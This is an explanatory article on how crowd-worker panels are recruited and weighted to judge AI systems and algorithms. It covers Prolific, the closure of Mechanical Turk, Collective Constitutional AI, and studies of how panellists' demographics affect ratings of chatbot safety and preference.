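# Crowd-Worker Panels for Judging AI and Algorithms: Recruitment, Representativeness and Limits

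## What a crowd panel is and how one judges an algorithm

A crowd panel is a group of people, usually recruited and paid through an online platform, who judge how an algorithm behaves. They might score a chatbot's answers, say whether a hiring program treats applicants fairly, or let researchers monitor what a social network shows them. AI companies use panels to train and test their models, and academics use them to study public attitudes. The panel's judgement is usually meant to represent that of a wider public, called the target population.

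A crowd worker is someone who does short paid tasks through an online platform, and the pool is everyone the platform can invite. The panel is the much smaller group from the pool who take part in one assessment. Each member is a panellist, though machine-learning papers more often use "rater" or "annotator". An item is whatever a panellist judges, whether one chatbot answer or a whole ranked feed.

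### From posting to payment

The basic transaction has changed little since Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks, in 2005. As Pew Research Center (2016) described it, a person or organisation (the requester) posts a task with directions, a reward and the qualifications a worker needs. The requester pays the workers who complete it and pays the platform a commission.

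On Prolific, a platform where many academics now recruit, a researcher drafts a study, sets the filters and the cost, and publishes it. Prolific then checks that the researcher's account can cover the payments, reserves the money, searches for suitable participants and emails them. The filters use participants' answers to a questionnaire about themselves, so a researcher can limit a study to people in one country or age range. A study without filters is open to the whole pool, first come, first served, though Prolific tempers this a little by sending fewer invitations to people who have done a lot of studies recently.

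The researcher also fixes the number of places. All eligible participants can see the study, and someone who sees the last place may find it taken by the time they click. This is common enough that Prolific has a help page about it, *Why am I not seeing studies or study places available?* A place opens up again if the person who took it gives it back.

The panellist does the task, often on a survey page that the researcher has built elsewhere, and submits it for the researcher to approve. Under Prolific's *Submission approval rules and timeframes*, payment should ideally follow within 24 to 48 hours, and any submission that nobody has reviewed after 21 days is approved automatically. The researcher can instead reject the work or ask the participant to withdraw it, for example after a technical fault. The participant is unpaid in either case, but according to Prolific's *Submissions guide*,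 the platform also penalises people for rejections and removes those who collect too many. Requesters can also shut out anyone whose approval rate is too low, so rejections on one task can keep a worker out of others. This system makes sense for transcription, where there is a right answer, but it suits opinion tasks less well because it gives people a reason to guess what the requester wants to hear.

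### What panellists do

The simplest task is to rate a single output. For example, a panellist reads a chatbot's answer to a question about mixing two medicines and scores it from 1 to 5 for how dangerous it would be to follow. These scores are absolute, so a requester can set a threshold that a model must meet. But people use scales differently, so two panellists who think an answer is equally dangerous may score it 3 and 4.

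Choosing between two outputs avoids that problem, because nobody has to decide what a rating of 3 means. On LMArena, a public website, people put questions to two anonymous AI models side by side and vote for the better response, and the votes feed a public leaderboard. But a vote only ranks the two responses, so the winner may still be a bad answer.

Ranking several outputs extends the same idea. A panellist might rank four summaries of one news article from best to worst. A ranking of *k* items contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four summaries yield six comparisons and nine would yield 36. But the six comparisons all come from one person in one sitting. If that person was careless or had odd tastes, this affects all six, and an analyst who treats them as six separate opinions will be overconfident.

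Judging whether a decision is fair is a different job, because the panellist usually works from a description. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,193 people from Prolific for *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*. Participants in the first experiment read about an algorithm that scored job applicants from their résumés and cover letters and recommended whom to interview. In the second, the algorithm scored defendants on their risk of reoffending and recommended whom to release on bail. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the algorithm favoured groups that had historically suffered discrimination, that it favoured historically privileged groups, that it treated everyone equally, or nothing further. They then rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6, along with its objectivity and how much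 they trusted and supported it.

For both hiring and bail, participants on average preferred equal treatment to favouring either the disadvantaged or the privileged. They rated favouring the disadvantaged higher than favouring the privileged in hiring, but rated the two about equally badly in bail decisions. They were judging a principle, as none of them saw a real algorithm make a real mistake. The description also didn't specify any groups, so each participant had to rely on their own idea of who was disadvantaged.

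In the last kind of task, panellists collect data and may not judge anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), a survey of ways regulators could examine social media, includes the "crowd-sourced audit", in which real users collect information from a platform while they use it, either by reporting what they see or by running a browser extension that records it. An auditor could instead write programs that pose as users, but the institute points out that these are at best a proxy for real people's activity and experience.

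For *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), researchers paid people to use a Chrome extension that logged the posts appearing on their screens on X (formerly Twitter), the links in those posts, and whether the person liked, commented on or reposted them. The extension could also switch someone's home page between X's algorithmic timeline and a chronological one, so the researchers could see what the algorithm changed for actual account holders and survey the same people about it. Audits of this kind need a separate recording tool for each platform. As of 2021, the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of demonstrations only on desktop computers, which leaves out whatever people see on their phones.

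### Where the panellists come from

Prolific is an open platform, as Mechanical Turk was. People sign up individually, and requesters post tasks directly to them. The requester sees each person's submission and does most of the screening and checking.

With a vendor-managed workforce, an outside company finds the workers, trains them on the client's instructions and delivers their judgements. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* (August 2026) lists Scale AI and Mercor among the newer firms that recruit people to help train AI models. A managed workforce suits long projects with extensive rulebooks, but the client may know little about who did the judging.

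A survey marketplace is a broker between researchers and the companies that supply respondents. A researcher might ask for 1,000 British adults with a fixed number in each age group, and the marketplace recruits them through several suppliers, such as reward apps and other companies' lists of willing respondents. People in the same survey may therefore have been recruited in different ways and for different rewards.

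Some voting sites rely on unpaid volunteers rather than crowd workers. LMArena, since renamed Arena, began as a PhD research experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, and now draws on a community of millions. Voters bring their own questions, so the questions are realistic, but only for the sort of person who visits a website to compare AI models.

To recruit a probability panel, the organiser draws names or addresses at random from a register that covers nearly the whole population and invites those people to join, so nobody can sign themselves up. The German Internet Panel, which studies economic and political attitudes, includes people who previously had little internet access, whom an ordinary online pool would miss. Recruiting this way is slower and more expensive than posting a task on Prolific.

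The extra money pays for a probability sample, in which each person's chance of selection is known. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 adults at random from a register of one million. Everyone on the register has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, so each person drawn stands for 1,000 people. If the researcher draws villagers at double that rate, to hear from more of them, each villager drawn stands for 500 people, and the researcher can undo the imbalance exactly. In general, a person with selection chance *p* stands for 1/*p* people.

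Open platforms, vendors, survey marketplaces and voting sites all supply opt-in samples, in which people signed themselves up and nobody knows the probability *p* that a given person would be selected. People who never opened an account had no chance of selection, and statistical adjustment can make the sample represent them only by assuming that they think like the people who did sign up. Samples built with quotas are still opt-in and need the same assumption. For example, Prolific's "representative sample" feature matches participants to the demographics of a country such as the UK or the US, which may well improve a panel but does not make it a random sample of the population.

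Probability panels also have a weakness, because many of the people invited decline. The organiser knows each person's chance of being invited but not their chance of accepting, so has to make assumptions about those who decline. However, the organiser does know how many declined and who was on the original list, while an opt-in pool has no equivalent record of the people who never joined.

### Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

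For much of the past two decades, "crowd worker" in a research paper meant someone on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a human player hidden inside. Amazon built the system to label product data for its own shop. It worked so well that Jeff Bezos decided to sell it to other companies, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the marketplace opened in 2005. Businesses and researchers were soon posting thousands of tasks, such as transcribing audio and captioning images.

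TechRadar reports that the service had more than 500,000 workers at its peak, though that figure is better read as a count of sign-ups than of people working on a given day. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes relying on the site as a full-time job and lists surveys, data collection, AI training, content moderation and government work among the tasks. Social scientists liked the service because it was quick and cheap. AI developers needed people to label training data, and Wheatley (2026) reports in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support* that from 2018 Amazon encouraged workers to annotate and review data for SageMaker, its machine-learning service.

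Amazon announced in a banner that Mechanical Turk would take no new customers from 30 July 2026 and that existing users would not notice any difference. News of a complete shutdown broke on 25 August. According to Kauffman, only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the notice on the site, and most of the workers Kauffman encountered heard the news from one another. Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) confirms that the site closed permanently on 30 September 2026. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which it was approved automatically. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services that companies had used to send out labelling and review jobs. Transaction histories stay available until 28 January 2027, so anyone who may need to document an old panel has until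 then to download theirs.

The closure matters for reading the research because so much of what people know about crowd panels comes from Mechanical Turk. Published figures on who its workers were, how carefully they answered and what pay they would accept describe a pool that nobody can now hire. Some of the lessons about method probably carry over, since the other open platforms hire and pay workers in much the same way, and some of the same people have presumably moved to them. But a requester who justifies a panel from Prolific or a vendor with an accuracy rate measured on Mechanical Turk is citing evidence about a different pool of workers under different rules.

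### Who ends up on the panel

The fairness experiments by Lima and colleagues, who were more careful than many, show how a pool narrows to a panel. Participants had to live in the United States, speak fluent English and have a Prolific account. They also needed at least 50 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%, which rules out newcomers. Eligible people then had to get a place, and the researchers collected answers at different hours over several days because the time at which a study runs can affect who takes part. Participants earned £1.20 for work that typically took eight or nine minutes. The paper's title calls them "laypeople", which is true, but they had a good deal of practice at answering surveys.

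Panellists are people who signed up, qualified and clicked in time. Whether this selection distorts the verdict depends on how much their opinions on the question differ from those of the rest of the public. Suppose that one adult in 100 belongs to a pool, that 60% of its members would call a certain chatbot answer harmful, and that 50% of all other adults would. The true figure for the public is then 50.1%, but a panel drawn at random from the pool will come out at around 60%. Hiring 10,000 panellists instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. The error is the share of the population outside the pool multiplied by the difference in opinion between members and everyone else, here 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 percentage points. If the two groups agree, the error is zero, however unusual the pool is in other ways. The difference can't be measured from the panel's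 answers alone, because the panel includes no one from outside the pool.

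## Deciding whom the panel speaks for

Before recruiting anyone, the organiser has to decide whose opinion the panel will represent and which statistic will summarise it. These two choices largely determine where to recruit, how many people to hire and whether to give some people's answers more weight than others'.

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of US adults find a chatbot's answers about medication acceptable. In this invented case, 30% of adults are aged 18–34, 32% are 35–54 and 38% are 55 or over. The regulator pays 1,000 people from an online pool to judge some answers, but the panel is much younger than the population: 50% are 18–34, 35% are 35–54 and 15% are 55 or over. The oldest group has 150 people instead of the 380 it would have in a proportional panel. Weighting can correct some of this imbalance, but only if those 150 think like other people their age.

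The target population is clear enough here, but the regulator also has to say in advance whether it wants the share of judgements that are favourable or the share of people who accept every answer. Suppose each panellist reads the same ten answers, and 90% of all the judgements are "acceptable". That could mean that everyone accepted nine answers and rejected one, so nobody accepts the whole set, or that nine people in ten accepted every answer and the tenth rejected them all, so 90% of people accept the whole set. The regulator also has to say which questions the answers should cover, since a chatbot that does well on hay fever may do badly on blood thinners.

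### Four possible targets

A company that wants to keep its customers will probably ask its current users. In a May 2026 poll of US adults by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, 29% said they use AI tools at least monthly for health information. In an earlier KFF poll, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers on physical health, though only 19% were very satisfied (Medical Economics, 2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) also reports that nearly all users find the information helpful. But among people who hadn't used AI, the earlier KFF poll found trust at only 18%. Satisfaction and trust aren't directly comparable, but a chatbot could clearly satisfy its users and still be rejected by everyone else. People who dislike a chatbot also tend to stop using it, which makes polls of the remaining users more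 favourable.

The user population also changes. KFF's 29% was up from about 17% two years earlier. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and first-time users, so a panel that matched last year's users may already be too young.

The people a system affects may never use it. In *Community-led AI Audits*, Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum give the example of a program that screens CVs, which is used by a human resources officer but affects the applicants. The officer could be pleased with a program that saves a week of reading even if it rejects good candidates from ethnic minorities.

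In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) measured this kind of split over welfare benefits. They asked 987 Americans to choose between public servants, who take eight weeks to decide a claim, and an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejects 5% to 30% more claims. Participants rated each of the 36 combinations of speed and error from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Among those who answered for themselves, people who claimed welfare scored the AI 5.9 points lower on average than people who didn't, and they scored it lower in all 36 combinations. Claimants made up only 21% of this group, so the overall average was about 4.7 points above theirs and 1.2 below everyone else's, and an agency that followed it would mostly be following the preferences of people who don't claim welfare.

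Non-claimants were also poor at answering on claimants' behalf. When asked to, they overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI by 6.4 points. In a second study, which offered 1,462 people in the UK a small bonus for accurate guesses, non-claimants still overestimated it by 4.2 points. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which could be chance. Knowing a claimant, or having claimed other benefits in the past, made no detectable difference. So an organiser who wants the views of affected people has to recruit some. But Dong and colleagues recruited all these participants on Prolific, according to an earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), and claimants who do online surveys may not be typical.

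A regulator usually answers to a whole country, so its panel would naturally represent the country's adults. People who never use a chatbot can still reasonably judge one, because they can read its answers as well as anybody, may start using it next year, and live under the same rules.

Including non-users matters more when there are more of them. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years and 29% expected it to be bad. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 9% expected a good effect and 54% a bad one. But these non-users were only 21% of adults, so dropping them would move the national figures from 18% good and 39% bad to roughly 20% and 35%. Most adults rarely or never use health chatbots, so for those the choice between a panel of users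 and a panel of all adults could change the verdict entirely.

The regulator's panel would be too young even if it were meant to represent only AI users. In the Annenberg survey, about two thirds of people aged 65 and over had used AI in the past month, so a representative sample of users would have far more than 15% aged 55 or over.

The last target is the world's adults, which suits a company that releases the same chatbot everywhere. An answer that recommends Tylenol and says to call 911 in an emergency might satisfy Americans, but it is much less useful in countries where the brand names and emergency number are different. No register of the world's adults exists, so in practice the organiser runs a set of national panels and has to decide how to combine their results. The organiser can weight countries by adult population, which gives India and China more than a third of the total weight,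 or weight all countries equally, which gives Iceland as much influence as India.

### The average, the groups and the objectors

After picking a target, the regulator can ask how people judge the chatbot on average, how each group judges it, or whether any group finds it unacceptable. Each question requires a different sample.

The average is *P* = Σ *W*<sub>g</sub>*p*<sub>g</sub>, where *W*<sub>g</sub> is a group's share of the target population and *p*<sub>g</sub> is the share of that group who accept the answers. To estimate *P*, the sample must resemble the target population on the traits that correlate with people's opinions, or the organiser must be able to weight it to match. The sample doesn't need many people from each group. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates *P* with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

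Estimating each *p*<sub>g</sub> separately takes far more people. KFF's May 2026 poll had a margin of 3 points for all 2,480 respondents, but 7 points for the 399 aged 18 to 29. The polling firm YouGov surveyed almost 52,000 Americans for Anthropic (2026), the AI company behind the Claude models. The national margin was 0.6 points, but the margin for Wyoming was still 9.1. A group that makes up 2% of the population would get about 20 places in a proportionate panel of 1,000, and its margin of around 22 points would be too wide to be useful.

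Organisers who want to hear from small groups usually give them more places than their share of the population. Dong and colleagues did this in the UK, where about half of their participants were welfare claimants. The plain average of such a sample no longer describes the country, so the organiser has to weight each group back to its real size before quoting a national average.

Asking whether *any* group objects also requires large groups, and the organiser needs to fix the list of groups and the pass mark beforehand. Otherwise, a group can seem to object purely by chance. If ten groups of 50 panellists each have a true acceptance rate of 60%, the probability that at least one group scores below 50% is about 45%. With 500 people in each group, it is close to zero. A low score in a small group is therefore a good reason to recruit more of its members and ask again.

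Finding an objection is easier than measuring how common it is. If a chatbot puts doses in a table that screen-reading software skips, a handful of blind users will discover this in an afternoon, while a panel of 1,000 may well miss it. A small, deliberately chosen group is therefore better than a representative one for finding objections. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) makes the related argument that living with a problem is a form of expertise, and that panellists are therefore not interchangeable.

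### Resembling the public and speaking for it

So far "speaks for" has meant "resembles", but in politics it usually means more. A member of parliament may be older and richer than the voters, but the voters chose that person and can remove them. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how the statistical and political meanings have become entangled. In the 1930s and 40s the pollster George Gallup promoted opinion polls to Americans as a "sampling referendum", though the polls had close ties to market research and served businesses, newspapers and political parties.

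Chasalow and Levy's history of American crop statistics shows how participation can be lost when a survey becomes more representative. In 1862 a farming magazine asked readers in every town to pick a man of good judgement to report on the local harvest, and the Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. These reporters were chosen because they weren't typical farmers, but their estimates proved unreliable, partly because neighbours misled them. In the 1920s the department began asking farmers about their own farms only, and it eventually moved to random sampling. By then, in a phrase they quote, "representativity had replaced participation". The change solved a measurement problem but ended the department's long relationships with its volunteers.

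There is a good case that a panel only needs to resemble the public. If the regulator only wants to know what share of adults find the answers acceptable, that is a question of fact, and panellists need no mandate to help answer it. The regulator makes the decision and is responsible for it. A well-matched panel also includes people who would never attend a public hearing, where those with time and strong opinions dominate. Discussion might even distort the measurement, because panellists would know much more than the public they are meant to resemble after a weekend of briefings from pharmacists.

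The case for asking more of a panel starts with how little the panellists control. Other people pick the chatbot, write the question, set the pass mark and decide what happens afterwards. Panellists can judge whether an answer is acceptable, but they can't say that the chatbot shouldn't give medical advice at all unless someone asks them. Chasalow and Levy warn of "participation-washing", in which a company gains legitimacy from consulting people who had no real influence. They also point out that some complaints about algorithms concern rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and that a right gives little protection if it depends on majority approval. Deliberation addresses a different weakness, that people may change their minds once they hear the other side.

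Galdon-Clavell and colleagues go furthest in giving control to affected communities, who help to choose the system to audit, set the research questions and decide how to use the findings. However, this approach doesn't produce an estimate of what a country thinks.

Which side is right depends on what the organiser claims. To say that most adults find a rule acceptable, the organiser needs a panel that closely matches the adult population. Even a perfect match would not justify saying that the public chose the rule, because that requires the public to have had the chance to choose.

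### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic encountered this distinction in 2023, two years before OpenAI's public input study. It was then training its Claude models on a "constitution", a list of principles that its staff had put together. With the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, it invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

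The panel was meant to represent US adults. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the partners considered recruiting through social media adverts, their own contacts or groups such as Black in AI, but chose a representative national sample as a manageable first step. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that they recruited 1,002 people through the survey company PureSpectrum and matched them to the adult population on age, gender, income and geography. They couldn't match on race because they depended on the company's demographic tools, and they didn't list education among the characteristics they matched.

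Huang and colleagues also screened for familiarity with AI. Applicants saw one list of topics they might have discussed with friends or family in the past month, and another of topics they might have read news articles about in the past four months. The researchers accepted only applicants who ticked generative AI or ChatGPT on both lists. They describe this as filtering out people with "no familiarity", but it was much stricter, because it would also have excluded someone who used ChatGPT every day but hadn't discussed it with friends or family in the past month.

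Huang and colleagues used the screen because people in pilots without it sent in spam and off-topic statements. They assumed that it wouldn't bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023). But about four adults in ten had heard nothing about it, and only 18% had heard a lot. Awareness was 41% among people with no more than a high school education, against roughly 80% among those with a postgraduate degree. About half of Black and Hispanic adults had heard of ChatGPT, compared with 78% of Asian adults. Women and people over 30 were also less likely to have heard of it.

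Awareness had probably risen by the time of the exercise, but the screen required much more than awareness. Matching on income couldn't make up for the people the screen excluded, because the low-income places still went to people who read and talked about AI. The panel therefore represented Americans who were already following the subject.

Participants voted on other people's proposed rules and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on a pool of statements that moderators had cut from 1,127 to 275. Huang and colleagues chose the winners using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and a statement's score was the share of one group who agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A rule with high overall support could therefore fail because too few people in one group agreed with it. For example, if one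 group contains 90% of the participants and 95% of that group like a rule, but only 40% of the other group do, overall support is 89.5%. The score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, well below the about 0.723 that a statement needed.

This is a version of the question about objectors, but it is limited because the groups were clusters of opinion. The researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so readers can't tell from the published analysis whether, for example, older people disliked a rule that passed.

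The partners' descriptions of the panel vary. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls it a "representative group of 1,000 Americans", while Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) calls it "roughly representative". Huang and colleagues are more careful, saying they want to avoid strong claims that the input represents the will of the US public as a whole. That caution seems right. Participants could propose rules, which most panels don't allow, but they didn't debate them with one another. The organisers wrote the 21 opening statements, moderated the rest, merged and reworded the winning statements, and set the cut-off so that the list would have as many ideas as Anthropic's own.

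Anthropic then trained one model on the public's list and another on its own list, and compared their answers to opinion-poll questions with those of real Americans. The model trained on the public's list matched Americans less closely, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had voted for an impartial chatbot, whereas most people answering an opinion poll take sides.

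## Whether a panel's make-up changes its verdict

An unrepresentative panel can still reach the right verdict. The regulator's panel in the earlier example had too few people aged 55 or over, but this doesn't matter if older and younger adults find the chatbot's answers equally acceptable. If instead 80% of people aged 18–34 accept the answers, along with 75% of those aged 35–54 and 60% of those aged 55 or over, then 70.8% of all adults accept them, but about 75% of the panel will.

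In general, the error is Σ (*w*<sub>g</sub> − *W*<sub>g</sub>)*p*<sub>g</sub>, where *w*<sub>g</sub> is a group's share of the panel, and *W*<sub>g</sub> and *p*<sub>g</sub> are, as before, its share of the target population and its acceptance rate. With only two groups, the error is one group's over-representation multiplied by the difference between its acceptance rate and the other group's. If a panel has 20 percentage points too many graduates, and graduates' acceptance rate is 10 points higher than other people's, the panel's acceptance rate will be 2 points too high. Like weighting, the formula assumes that the panellists from each group think like the rest of that group.

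An error changes the verdict only if it moves the panel's result across the pass mark. The regulator's error of about 4.5 points produces the wrong verdict if the pass mark is 73%, but not if it is 60%. So the organiser needs to know which traits go with different judgements on the task, and how big the differences are.

### Which chatbot people prefer

For the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 AI models. Each participant picked a topic and chatted with two anonymous models at once, sending each message to both. After at least three turns, the participant chose the better model or declared a tie, first on four qualities, such as communication style, and then overall.

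Petrova and colleagues recruited people in 22 strata, which are groups that an organiser fills or analyses separately. The strata in each country were three age bands, four ethnic groups and the main political affiliations. They then estimated a ranking of the models for each group and an overall ranking weighted to census figures.

Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall and among older people in both countries.

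However, ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the models below the top few were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in a model's win rate could move it several places. An average shift of 2.8 places out of 28 shows that the age groups had different tastes, but not that they disagreed strongly.

All three authors work for Prolific, which supplied the participants and sells researchers tools for selecting people by age, ethnicity and politics. The company therefore benefits from a finding that these traits matter. The authors have released the data, so others can check the analysis.

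The finding that age matters most also applies only to the three traits they compared (age, ethnicity and politics), since they didn't stratify by gender or education. The 22 groups also overlapped. A young Hispanic Democrat could take part once for each trait, and again in later rounds. The statistical model adds up the effects of the three traits, as though being old changed a Republican's tastes in the same way as a Democrat's. When Petrova and colleagues checked this against how often people declared ties, particular combinations of two traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation between groups. The highest figure came from politics and ethnicity in the UK, where some combinations had very few observations, such as the 26 from Black supporters of Reform UK.

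HUMAINE's participants called a tie in 10% of overall verdicts but in 65% of verdicts on "trust, ethics and safety". The models may have been equally safe, but participants also had little evidence to judge by. Most of their chats were requests for information, and a conversation about recipes or football seldom leads a chatbot to do anything unsafe. HUMAINE is therefore weak evidence about whether different groups have the same idea of safety, although it is good evidence about which chatbots people like talking to.

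### Which conversations people find unsafe

Researchers at Google tested safety more directly. They used conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe, and collected far more judgements of each than the usual three to five.

In the first experiment in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 96 people in India and the US judged 990 conversations. Forty people rated each conversation on 24 safety questions. Four months later, the researchers repeated the exercise with a second group of 96, including 19 people from the first.

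About a quarter of the conversations received nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes. An ordinary panel of five would reach a nearly random verdict on such a conversation, and about one time in 16 it would be unanimous, making the verdict look certain.

Some of the disagreement followed group lines. Women's ratings were similar to one another and significantly different from men's, and Americans agreed with each other more than Indians did. These results measure agreement, so they don't show which group was stricter. Individuals were also inconsistent, which quotas can't correct. Of the 19 people who took part twice, 11 changed their answer to the same question at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

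*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains the ratings of the 990 conversations and a new set of ratings, for which 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers tried to recruit equal numbers from every combination of three age groups and four racial groups. They removed 19 people for careless work, leaving 104. A conversation counted as unsafe if the panellist saw any of 16 possible problems.

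Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, then analysed all three rounds together. Their statistical model estimates the effect of demographic traits after accounting for how unsafe each conversation seems to people in general and how strict each panellist is. Race on its own made no clear difference, and the evidence for gender on its own was inconclusive. Combinations of the two mattered more. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to do so than White people of either gender. Homan and colleagues also report a strong effect of age but contradict themselves about whether older or younger people were stricter.

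Some gaps varied with the conversation. Among Indigenous panellists, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones. Among White panellists, it rose by only 11 percentage points. There were just ten Indigenous panellists, so the exact figures are unreliable.

In the clearest example, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 panellists, 61 rated this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black panellists and 36% of the 25 White ones. By majority vote, an all-Black panel would have failed the reply, while an all-White panel would have passed it. Homan and colleagues chose this example to make a point, and with groups this small, a few such gaps could appear by chance among 350 conversations. But chance is a less likely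 explanation here because the history of lynching gives Black Americans an obvious reason to react differently.

Using experts instead of the crowd changed the verdicts more than most demographic changes would. Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority verdict on each of the 350 conversations with that of a trust and safety specialist. The two disagreed on 34% of them, and in most of those cases the specialist said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". A panel perfectly balanced by race and age may still reach very different verdicts from the company's safety team.

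### Traits that matter for one task and not another

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (*GRASP*, 2023) developed a way to find out which traits matter for a given task. They divide how much members of a group agree with one another by how much they agree with everyone else. A score of 1 means that the two levels of agreement are the same, and a higher score means that members agree more with one another. To check whether a score could be due to chance, they shuffle the demographic labels among the panellists many times, without changing anyone's answers, and see how often the shuffled groups produce a score as extreme as the real one.

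On the 350 chatbot conversations, neither age nor gender mattered by itself. White men scored 1.26, partly because they strongly preferred "safe" to "unsafe", and Asian women scored 0.54, meaning they agreed with outsiders more than with each other. Each of these groups had only nine people. In a second dataset, about 4,300 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media posts were, and age and region both mattered. Western Europeans scored 1.22 and North Americans 1.31. An organiser who assumed from the chatbot data that age was unimportant would have been wrong about the second task.

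*Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,179 Americans on Prolific to rate how harmful they found biased image search results. When the results showed only men for "professor style" or only White men for "doctor", 69% of women and others whose gender is marginalised considered them harmful, compared with 45% of men. The gap was 18 or 19 points for results that showed only straight couples and for results that showed only White babies or chief executives. People from sexual minorities also rated all three kinds of results as more harmful than straight people did.

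The statistical analysis found no reliable difference by race in how participants judged the pictures of White babies and chief executives. Among participants from marginalised races, 63% found those pictures harmful, compared with 66% of White participants. For the pictures of couples, participants from marginalised races were slightly less likely to see harm. Kingsley and colleagues suggest that growing awareness of bias may have made people of all races more sensitive to it, though they call this speculative. They also found higher ratings among people who had often experienced discrimination and among those with friends or relatives from gender or sexual minorities, two characteristics for which few panels set quotas.

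*Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of fairness in content moderation with 1,000 workers from Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The workers read pairs of often toxic comments that were identical except for the group they mentioned, such as men in one and women in the other, and said whether it would be unfair to delete one and keep the other. Their age, education and politics made a difference, but gender and race did not significantly affect their own opinions. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were 0.79 times as high for workers whose education had stopped at high school as for graduates. If 30% of graduates would accept it, for example, about 25% of the high school group would. As with the DICES analysis, the direction of the age effect is unclear, because the paper's table and text are inconsistent.

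Those differences are probably larger than they would be for ordinary comments, because Agis Lerner and colleagues chose the pairs that had divided people most in an earlier study. They also asked the same workers to guess what the average American would say. Race and LGBTQ+ identity did affect these guesses, so even rewording the question can change which traits matter.

| Study | What people judged | Traits that made a difference | Traits with little or no clear effect on their own |
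|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and colleagues | Preferred chatbot | Age, then politics and ethnicity | Gender and education not compared |
| Homan and colleagues | Safety of chatbot replies | Age; race combined with gender | Race, gender |
| Prabhakaran and colleagues | Offensiveness of posts | Region, age | Being a man or a woman |
| Kingsley and colleagues | Harm from biased image searches | Gender, sexual orientation, experience of discrimination | Race |
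| Agis Lerner and colleagues | Equal treatment of comments | Age, education, politics | Gender, race |

### The case that demographics explain little

The best evidence on the other side comes from attempts to predict individual people's ratings. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or, for the 350 DICES conversations, safety. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small AI model from Meta, to predict each person's ratings. One version received only the text. Others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an ID number unique to that person, or both.

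For people who were also in the training data, including their demographics improved the predictions somewhat. Including their ID helped far more, and adding demographics to the ID gave almost no further benefit. For new people, demographics hardly helped. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the earlier improvement came mostly from people with a unique combination of traits, whose description had served as a kind of ID. If only one panellist is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a degree, the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

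This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know from a person's age and race what they will find offensive, but it is weaker evidence that groups don't differ. The safety data contained only 104 people, and a dozen Latina women are too few for a model to learn much about what they have in common. The researchers also tested only four traits, leaving out politics and personal experience.

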